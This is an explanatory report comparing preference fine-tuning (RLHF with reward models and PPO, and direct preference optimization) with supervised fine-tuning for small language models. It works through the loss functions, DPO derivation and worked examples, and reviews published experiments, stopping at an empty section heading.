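# Preference fine-tuning of small language models, and how it differs from supervised fine-tuning

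## Small models, example answers and comparisons

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, after which it can continue almost any passage. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, for which they can use several kinds of data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers, which the model learns to reproduce. Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons, in which a person or a second language model (an AI judge) reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers often use both methods in sequence on the same model, so the effects of one are easily mistaken for those of the other.

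In this report, a small language model has up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but definitions vary. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes putting small models into a mobile application, sets the limit at 3 billion, while *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) gives a range of hundreds of millions to a few billion.

### Why anyone uses a small model

Phones set the tightest limits. In *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report*, Alibaba's MNN Team (2026) chose its model's size to meet two requirements on the device, peak memory of at most 300 megabytes and a speed of at least 200 tokens per second (a token is a word or a piece of one). The team tried models with about 50 million to 1.3 billion parameters on an iPad Pro, and the largest that met both requirements had about 300 million. The team wanted a model on the device for quick responses, lower cloud bills, privacy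 and offline use. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) illustrates the privacy benefit with a patient's medication schedule and a customer's bank details, which can stay on the phone. *As We May Search* (2026) notes that Chrome already ships Google's Gemini Nano to summarize text locally and that Apple Intelligence runs models on the device.

Other users have a narrow task and don't need a general model. *Little Brains, Big Feats* gives examples such as chatbots for a single domain, document processing, and question answering over medical or legal material. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) recommend that social scientists start with small, open models, mainly because researchers must be able to rerun the same task to replicate a finding.

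Users who choose a small model over a large cloud model give up some knowledge and some reliability. Given the same prompt, the small model may wrap its structured output in stray formatting, translate the field names into another language, stop in the middle of a word, or fill a valid structure with wrong values. *Less Is More* reports that compensating for these faults took a good deal of engineering. Some of them are faults in the form of the output, which fine-tuning can change.

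### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

At each position in a text the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The same numbers give a probability for any complete answer, including one that the model did not write. In the notation of Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, slightly adapted, the probability of an answer *y* of *n* tokens to a prompt *x* is

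$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}),$$

where π stands for the model. Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and everything before it in the answer.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 70,000, even though each token was likely. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (about −11.2 here). A good long answer can have a lower log-probability than a bad short one, so log-probability alone is a poor measure of quality. Fine-tuning is concerned with how it changes. SFT and preference fine-tuning both work by shifting token probabilities, but they differ in which answers they shift and in what direction.

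### What pretraining leaves out

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page, the objective in pretraining, is different from doing what a user asks. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the difference with two very large models of the same size, given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush. The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar trivia, while Tülu 3 405B, which had been through post-training (the general name for everything after pretraining), gave Bush's dates in office and stopped. The contrast is weaker with recent pretrained models, which have become more flexible as developers improved the data mixture, according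 to a footnote in Lambert's lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

In this literature, to "align" a model means to make its behavior fit what its users and developers want. A reader can judge this from the answer by checking whether the model follows the instruction, refuses a harmful request, avoids inventing facts, and takes a suitable tone. Ouyang and colleagues started from the formula "helpful, honest and harmless" and broke it into specific questions for their labelers, the people they paid to judge answers. The questions covered whether the model attempted the right task, kept to explicit constraints such as a two-paragraph limit, gave harmful advice, or wrote something unsuitable for a customer assistant. They also tried a broader question, whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped it because labelers had to speculate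 about how somebody would use the text.

Even the narrower criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, can conflict. When a user asked for something harmful, the team had labelers prioritize helpfulness while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. About 40 contractors made these judgments following the researchers' instructions, and the researchers acknowledge in the paper that the result matches that group's stated preferences, not human values at large.

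### One prompt, two kinds of data

Lambert gives two answers to the same anxious message, one blunt and one warm. If a labeler prefers the warm one, shortened versions of these answers give the following training data.

| Data for the prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." | Text |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | "That sounds stressful. Do one run-through now, choose the two points people should remember, then get some rest." |
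| Preference pair: chosen answer | "That sounds stressful. Do one run-through now, choose the two points people should remember, then get some rest." |
| Preference pair: rejected answer | "You'll be fine. Go over the slides a few times, sleep, and stop overthinking it." |

The demonstration gives the model a target at every token, which is a lot of information about one good answer, but it doesn't show which parts made the answer good. A model that tends to write "worrying" where the demonstration has "stressful" gets the same kind of correction as one that tends to leave out the advice to rest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a basic weakness of imitation, since the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a harmless synonym. The objective also pushes the model to make every demonstration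 probable, including the poor ones.

The preference pair adds a single judgment, that the warmer answer is better. Both answers recommend practice and sleep, so the judgment applies only to their differences, chiefly the sympathy in the first sentence. The pair also gives the model an answer to avoid, which a demonstration never does. But the warmer answer is longer too, and we can't tell from this pair alone whether the labeler liked the warmth or the length. A comparison can only rank answers that already exist. If a small model never produces a decent answer to some kind of question, comparing two of its bad answers won't supply one, but a demonstration might.

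Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason for the turn to preference data. Ranking answers is also easier than grading them. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale.

### Preference learning from 2019 to 2023

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI established much of the method that later work followed, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Two of their tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone and to continue it with vivid physical description. For each of these, labelers made about 5,000 choices, each time picking the best of four continuations. The team trained a reward model, which scores answers, to predict those choices. They then tuned GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, sampling answers,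 scoring them, and making high-scoring ones more probable. Labelers preferred the tuned model's text to the original's 86 to 88 percent of the time.

A score for cheerfulness does not measure coherence, and a model trained only to raise it ends up writing cheerful nonsense. So the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is measured against a frozen copy called the reference model, which in later work is normally the SFT checkpoint. The distance between the two models is the KL divergence. One can estimate it by sampling answers from the tuned model and averaging how much higher each answer's log-probability is under that model than under the reference model. It is zero only when the two models assign identical probabilities. If the tuned model gives its own answers, on this logarithmic average, ten times the probability that the reference model does,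 the divergence is about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. A setting called beta fixes the weight of the penalty, and Lambert explains that a larger beta keeps the model closer to its starting point.

The same experiments show why the source of the compared answers matters. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the system that acts), while off-policy data come from other models or from people. As the model changes, answers sampled at the start of training become less like the ones it now produces. When Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of fresh samples during training, labelers preferred the resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts to those of a model trained on a fixed early set 71 percent of the time. Fresh samples made no difference on the style tasks.

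Researchers also got their first clear warning about relying on labelers' judgments from work on summarization. The models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source. Labelers liked the results, possibly because copied text is quick to check for accuracy. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising the labeling more closely, using larger models and collecting about 65,000 comparisons. They measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one written by the post's author. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons won 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Length explained part of the difference, since the preference-trained models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their scores by about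 5 percentage points, which reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to the prompts OpenAI's customers wrote, producing InstructGPT. They ran SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000, and did reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned, so this widely cited comparison measures the combined effect of demonstrations and preferences. In the team's fuller ranking, a well-written prompt improved GPT-3, SFT improved it further, and training on comparisons brought an additional gain. Training on preferences did not always make the models more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models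 beat their GPT-3 counterparts, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

Few groups outside the large laboratories could reproduce this pipeline, which uses several models at once and samples from one of them throughout training. In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling. They tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Uptake was slow at first. In *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject, Lambert recalls that people needed until about the fall to find data and settings that worked.

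Zephyr-7B helped make DPO popular. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from the open model Mistral 7B, ran SFT on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and then applied DPO to pairs built from GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers. They collected no human labels, and a training run took two to four hours on 16 data-center GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Meta's Llama2-Chat-70B, which is ten times as large and was trained on human feedback, scored 6.86.

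A smaller experiment in the same paper compares the two methods more directly. After SFT alone, the model scored 6.64. A further round of SFT on the top-rated answers in the preference data lowered the score to 6.19, while a round of DPO on pairs from the same data raised it to 7.00. With DPO but no SFT, the model scored 4.76 and had trouble even with the format of a conversation. In this experiment, then, the good answers helped only when they were paired with worse ones, and only after SFT. The evidence is weaker than these scores suggest, though. On the second benchmark, AlpacaEval, DPO raised the win rate (the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model to a fixed opponent) from 85.7 to 86.1 percent, well inside the margin of error. GPT-4 also rated the training answers as well as grading the tests, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it favors verbose answers and models distilled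 from it. They did not address safety.

### The usual order of stages in 2025 and 2026

By late 2024, open recipes had settled on three stages. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) summarizes them by saying that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgment. In the last stage, a program, such as a unit test or a check against the known answer, replaces the reward model. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 was trained with SFT, then DPO, then the verifiable stage, and the institute's Olmo 3 kept that order in December 2025 (Lambert and Timbers, 2026, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*).

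In 2026 several large developers moved to a different final training step. They train a set of specialist models, then have one student model sample its own answers and train it to bring its token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. Lambert and Timbers stress that this is far from universal, but it has also been used on very small models. The MNN Team trained its 300-million-parameter model this way, without a separate preference stage. It ran SFT on 3 million question-and-answer pairs, then distilled from four specialist teachers trained with reinforcement learning, and finally trained the model to tolerate low-precision arithmetic on a phone.

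## How imitation and comparison change a model's probabilities

SFT and preference fine-tuning use different losses. A loss is a number that gets smaller as the model fits its training data better. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, each of which should lower the loss a little.

### What a demonstration changes

The SFT loss is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations:

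$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})\Big].$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over the prompts and answers in the dataset. At each step the software computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction.

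To predict the next token, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the demonstrated token has probability *p*, the SFT gradient pushes its score up with strength 1 − *p* and pushes every other token's score down with strength equal to that token's own probability. For example, the warm answer to the panicking speaker begins "That sounds stressful". Suppose that after "That sounds" the model gives "stressful" a probability of 0.3, "worrying" 0.4 and "boring" 0.1. SFT then pushes "stressful" up with strength 0.7, "worrying" down with 0.4 and "boring" down with 0.1. The harmless synonym is pushed down four times as hard as the tactless word only because it started with a higher probability. The gradient can't take into account which alternatives are bad because the demonstration doesn't include that information.

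With unlimited data and training, SFT would give each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate why this is a problem with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but if it only matched what people write, it would assert it half the time.

The same parameters produce every answer, so a training step that makes one answer more probable also changes the probabilities of others. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, measured this by running SFT on a model of 350 million parameters, using only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogue preferences. The log-probability of the rejected answers rose too, and some became more probable than the chosen ones. This may be because the model mostly learns the style of dialogue answers at this stage, and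 rejected answers share that style. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* hypothesizes that similar spillover strengthens some kinds of invented fact, as when a fine-tuned model answers question A with phrases or facts from the answer to question B.

### From comparisons to a reward

Learning from comparisons requires a rule that links a judge's choice to the quality of the two answers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every answer a hidden reward *r*, and the gap between two rewards determines how often the judge prefers one answer to the other:

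$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the judge is equally likely to pick either. With a gap of 1 between the rewards, the judge picks the better answer 73 percent of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95 percent. The rule therefore allows for a judge who sometimes picks the worse answer, but not for circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which can arise when a dataset pools people with different tastes. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only determine the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt.

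To build a reward model, developers usually take a copy of the SFT model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They train it to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. With *y*<sub>c</sub> for the chosen answer and *y*<sub>r</sub> for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

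The language model should then write answers with high rewards while staying near the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The penalty prevents the cheerful but nonsensical text that Ziegler and colleagues worried about, and it also preserves variety. Without it, the best policy would give the single top-scoring answer every time. The penalty also keeps the model producing the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately.

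This objective is an average over answers that the model itself writes by picking discrete tokens, and a gradient can't pass through those picks. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning method for this problem, works by trial instead. The current model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The software subtracts from each score beta times the amount by which the answer's log-probability under the current model exceeds its log-probability under the reference model. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected score, and training makes choices more probable if they led to a better score than expected and less probable if they led to a worse one. PPO also limits how much a single update can gain by moving the model away from the version that wrote the batch. The updated model then writes the next batch. Liu, Fang and colleagues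 (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the critic requires extra computation and memory, and that newer methods such as RLOO and GRPO do without it. A run with a critic involves four networks (the model, its reference, the reward model and the critic), whereas DPO involves two.

### From the reward to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues removed the sampling by solving the objective on paper. Lambert sets out the algebra line by line. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the model's own answers, so both parts of the objective fit under one average, that of *r* − β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>). Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and since *r*/β is the logarithm of *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, everything fits into a single fraction:

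$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{w(x,y)}\right], \qquad w(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

This would be a KL divergence between the model and the denominator if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to 1. Dividing it by its own sum over all possible answers, *Z*(*x*), repairs that. *Z* depends on the prompt and the reward, and the choice of π can't affect it, so the division leaves the best π unchanged. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore the repaired denominator:

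$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Beta sets how steeply the factor grows. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by about 2.7 when beta is 1, and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

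Nobody can compute *Z* for real text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10<sup>250</sup> possible answers of just 50 tokens. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with *Z* is the same in both, so it cancels. Nothing of value goes with it: Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by an amount per prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best model. Putting the trainable model π in the place of π* gives the DPO loss:

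$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right].$$

The quantity *m* is the margin. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each of the two models. The loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, except that the language model's own change in log-probability now serves as the reward. Its gradient is

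$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A DPO step combines an SFT step on the chosen answer with an equally weighted SFT step in reverse on the rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) treats deliberately lowering the rejected answer's probability as the key difference between how SFT and DPO change a model. In its experiments, most answers lost probability much faster under DPO than under SFT at the same learning rate.

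The subtraction also determines which tokens the model trains on. If both answers open with the same sentence, the model gives that sentence the same probability in both, so the two gradients cancel. Only the tokens from the first difference onward contribute to the gradient. These include phrases that occur in both answers after that point, because the text before them differs. SFT on the chosen answer would train on the shared opening as well.

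The weight σ(−*m*) is the probability that the model, treated as a judge of the two responses, currently assigns to the wrong order. Pairs the model orders wrongly therefore affect the model most, while those it already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight and found that it could make the model's text degenerate.

### One pair with beta at 0.1

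Training starts from the reference model, so all log-probability changes are zero at first. The table follows one pair from there.

| Stage | Chosen answer, change in log-probability | Rejected answer, change in log-probability | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| After some training | +2 | −8 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| After much more training | +5 | −25 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
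| If training on other pairs had moved it the wrong way | −4 | +6 | −1.0 | 1.313 | 0.73 |

At the start, the model has no preference and the loss is the logarithm of 2. In the second row, the chosen answer has become about 7 times as probable as it was and the rejected one about 3,000 times less probable. The gap in log-probability is 10, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives a margin of 1.0, which corresponds to a predicted 73 percent chance that the judge prefers the chosen answer. The weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.27, so this pair now has about half as much effect on the parameters as before.

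A higher beta limits how far training moves the model. In the same example with beta at 0.5, a gap of only 2 would be enough for a margin of 1.0. A gap of 10 would make the margin 5 and the weight less than 0.01, so the pair would contribute almost nothing.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability. If the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 3 and the rejected answer's fell by 13, the loss would be the same 0.313, so training can appear to succeed while the chosen answer becomes less likely. This is called likelihood displacement. For a pair with a single fixed label, the loss never reaches zero, so only the weakening gradient and the end of the run limit how far the gap grows.

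### Where training would end

A single pair shows the direction of movement. To see the destination one has to consider all the answers to a prompt together, and Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) do this in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They describe the dataset by two distributions, one for how often each answer occurs as the chosen one and one for how often it occurs as the rejected one. Their theorem gives the model that minimizes the DPO loss:

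$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled to sum to 1. Pan and colleagues prove the result with calculus, but it also follows more directly from the fact that DPO trains a classifier to predict which of two answers, *a* and *b*, was chosen. If the chosen and rejected answers come independently from their two distributions, the odds in favor of *a* are π<sub>chosen</sub>(*a*) π<sub>rejected</sub>(*b*) to π<sub>chosen</sub>(*b*) π<sub>rejected</sub>(*a*). The classifier's loss is smallest when the margin equals the logarithm of these odds. Writing out that equation and collecting the terms for each answer gives the formula. This argument holds whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true.

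Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the reference model gives with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rejected answers follow the same distribution, as they would if the reference model had written them. The chosen answers come from a teacher that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The ratios of chosen to rejected probabilities are then 0.4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

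| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model and rejected answers | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chosen answers, which are also the SFT target | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| DPO optimum, beta 2 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| DPO optimum, beta 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| DPO optimum, beta 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| DPO optimum, beta 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

When beta is 1, the rejected distribution and the reference cancel, and DPO reaches the same distribution as SFT on the chosen answers. When beta is 2, it stops partway there. When beta is 0.5, the ratios in the formula are squared, and the probability of B rises to 0.81, although the teacher gives B only 60 percent of the time. SFT on the same chosen answers would stop at 0.60 however long it ran, because it only imitates the teacher.

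Pan and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from their theorem, that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve. The example supports this for single answers, since no beta produces an answer D that the reference model never gives. But if B is the best answer, the trained model is better on average than the teacher. How large this improvement is in practice is less clear. Pan and colleagues note that developers often set beta between 0.03 and 0.1. In this example, that would leave the model with practically one answer, but real runs make only a few passes over the data and don't come near the optimum.

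The ratio measures how much more common an answer is among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, not how good the answer is. Suppose the chosen answers stay the same, but the rejected ones are now split 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 between A, B and C. B still makes up most of the chosen answers, but it is even more common among the rejected ones. With beta at 1, the optimum is about 0.69 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.14 for C, so DPO moves the model toward A, while SFT would still move it toward B. If the chosen and rejected distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 for every answer and the optimum is the reference model itself.

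Training on comparisons can also amount to approximate imitation. Pan and colleagues consider a variant of DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the model generates new rejected answers throughout training. Training then pushes down the probabilities of the model's own typical answers, but this push cancels out on average because probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can't make all its answers less likely at once. For small values of beta, the remaining gradient is approximately the SFT gradient on the chosen answers plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods ended with similar results. In ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset whose rejected answers come independently from the reference model, the cancellation is exact only at the first step. After that, the model changes and the old rejected answers are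 no longer typical of it, so pushing them down starts to have a net effect.

### Why a small model may not get there

Real projects only partly meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem treats the chosen and rejected answers as independent draws, which is reasonable when a teacher writes every chosen answer and the small model writes every rejected one. The assumption fits poorly when a judge compares two samples from the same model, because whether an answer is chosen then depends on the other answer. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum is the earlier formula that includes the reward, and Pan and colleagues say that this matches the theorem's result only in certain cases.

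The ratio must also be defined for every answer, so each one must appear among both the chosen and the rejected answers. Most preference datasets have only one or two pairs per prompt. Pan and colleagues prove that a gradient step on the DPO loss doesn't change the probability of a good answer that is absent from the data. Their proof assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately. In a real network, the probabilities of unseen answers do change, as those of the rejected answers did in the experiment by Hong and colleagues, but the loss doesn't ensure that they change in a good direction.

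The closed-form solution also assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. But a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't set every probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses a small constructed example to show what can go wrong. Three answers start out equally likely, and their true rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The model has a single parameter, and turning it up makes A more likely and B less likely, with C in between. Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between A and C. DPO fits them by making A more likely than C, which requires turning the parameter up, and this makes B, the best answer, less likely.

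If the dataset contains only A–C comparisons and beta is 10, the probabilities end at about 0.37 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.33 for C. The average reward falls from 1 to 0.97, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Reinforcement learning on the true rewards would lower the same parameter and favor B. Gopalan and colleagues attribute this failure to how DPO resolves such a conflict. It picks the rewards that best fit the comparisons from those the model can represent, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs, so the outcome depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

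The case proves that such failures can happen, but it doesn't show that they are common. The analysis also assumes a large beta, which keeps the model near its starting point. But a smaller model has fewer ways to raise one answer's probability without disturbing another's, so we would expect it to face these conflicts more often and end further from the optimum in the table above.

### Why it may help to learn judging first

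SFT, reward modeling and DPO are all forms of maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. The data are demonstrations for SFT and observed preferences for reward modeling and DPO. The two-stage method, which trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning, seems unnecessarily indirect by comparison. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that it produces the same model as fitting the preferences directly, if reward models and language models can express the same set of rewards and the optimization is exact. They have a matching result for demonstrations, using SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. With a simplified loss, SPIN's average update is exactly the SFT update.

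Two-stage methods, which train a reward model first, often outperform methods that train directly on the comparisons, even though information theory gives no reason to expect this. A reward model can't hold more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and the answers sampled from a language model add none.

To find out why, Swamy and colleagues ran controlled experiments on the Reddit summarization task with Pythia models. In the offline version, they applied DPO to the existing human comparisons. In the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The language model then wrote 25 summaries per post, and DPO trained it on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both versions used the same optimizer and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate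 was higher by a fairly steady 10 to 12 points as the team varied the amount of preference data. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgments.

Two explanations fit these results badly. One is that online samples merely make optimization easier. More samples should then help, but nearly tripling the number of training examples with prompts from the SFT data barely changed the win rate. The other is that reward models do better because they can use more varied data. Online training should then stop helping on narrow data, but when all the comparisons came from the SFT model's own summaries, a round of online training after offline DPO still raised the win rate. Online training from the SFT checkpoint did only about as well as offline DPO in that setting, since it amounted to relabeling the same kind of summaries.

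Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a decent reward model but not enough to learn directly how to write. The second stage then searches only among language models that are best under some simple rule, whereas offline DPO searches among all of them. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one of equal size, and that a larger one did no better.

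The hypothesis also implies that the advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than writing, and the team tested this in two ways. First, they had the model summarize each post in two words, which leaves little to plan, with GPT-4o supplying the comparisons. Online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. Second, they kept the summaries at normal length but replaced human judgment with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. Judging by that score requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training brought no gain, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

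These experiments compare two ways of using preferences. None includes a model trained on demonstrations alone, so the conclusion that a method that beats offline DPO also beats imitation relies on the general argument and on other groups' results. The argument does apply to imitation, because a set of demonstrations, like a set of comparisons, can be too small to determine how to write well. The two-word test is probably the most useful part for someone with a small model and a narrow task. A model that picks a category or fills in a short field has little to gain from learning to judge first, while one that writes paragraphs may gain a good deal.

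There is also evidence against part of the explanation. Any language model trained with DPO can be used to score answers by how much their probability has risen relative to the reference model. Such implicit reward models tend to rank answers less accurately than ordinary ones, and Swamy and colleagues attribute this to DPO having to learn scoring and generation at once. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested that idea on the task of finding a round trip that visits each point in a network once, which is hard to do but easy to check. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of valid and invalid trips. It then scored the valid trip higher in 99.3 percent of new pairs, slightly above the 98.0 percent of an ordinary reward model, but it never generated a valid trip itself. The model had evidently learned to recognize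 valid trips without learning to generate them, so the need to learn both can't be what holds implicit reward models back in general.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how the two kinds of reward model handle wording. An ordinary reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole answer, in which paraphrases lie close together. An implicit one depends on the probabilities of the specific tokens in the answer, so raising the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. In tests on six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the ordinary reward models did better when the answers were paraphrased or translated. The implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were not in the training data. Both groups find that a separate reward model has an advantage on familiar kinds of text, but they disagree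 about the cause.

The round-trip experiment also matters for DPO. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can separate every good answer from every bad one by a given margin while the total probability of good answers grows by a factor of at most *e* to the power of margin over beta. For a margin of 1.0 and a beta of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in a trillion tries, the trained model could rank every pair correctly and still give a correct answer only about once in 45 million tries.

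## Deciding whether comparisons will add anything to good demonstrations

Before paying for comparisons, a team should find out whether more or better demonstrations would work as well. It can't tell from the loss functions alone, because the outcome also depends on what the model has already learned and who supplies the new data. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the prompts or the answers fixed and change only the kind of training.

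### Learning from answers worse than the model's own

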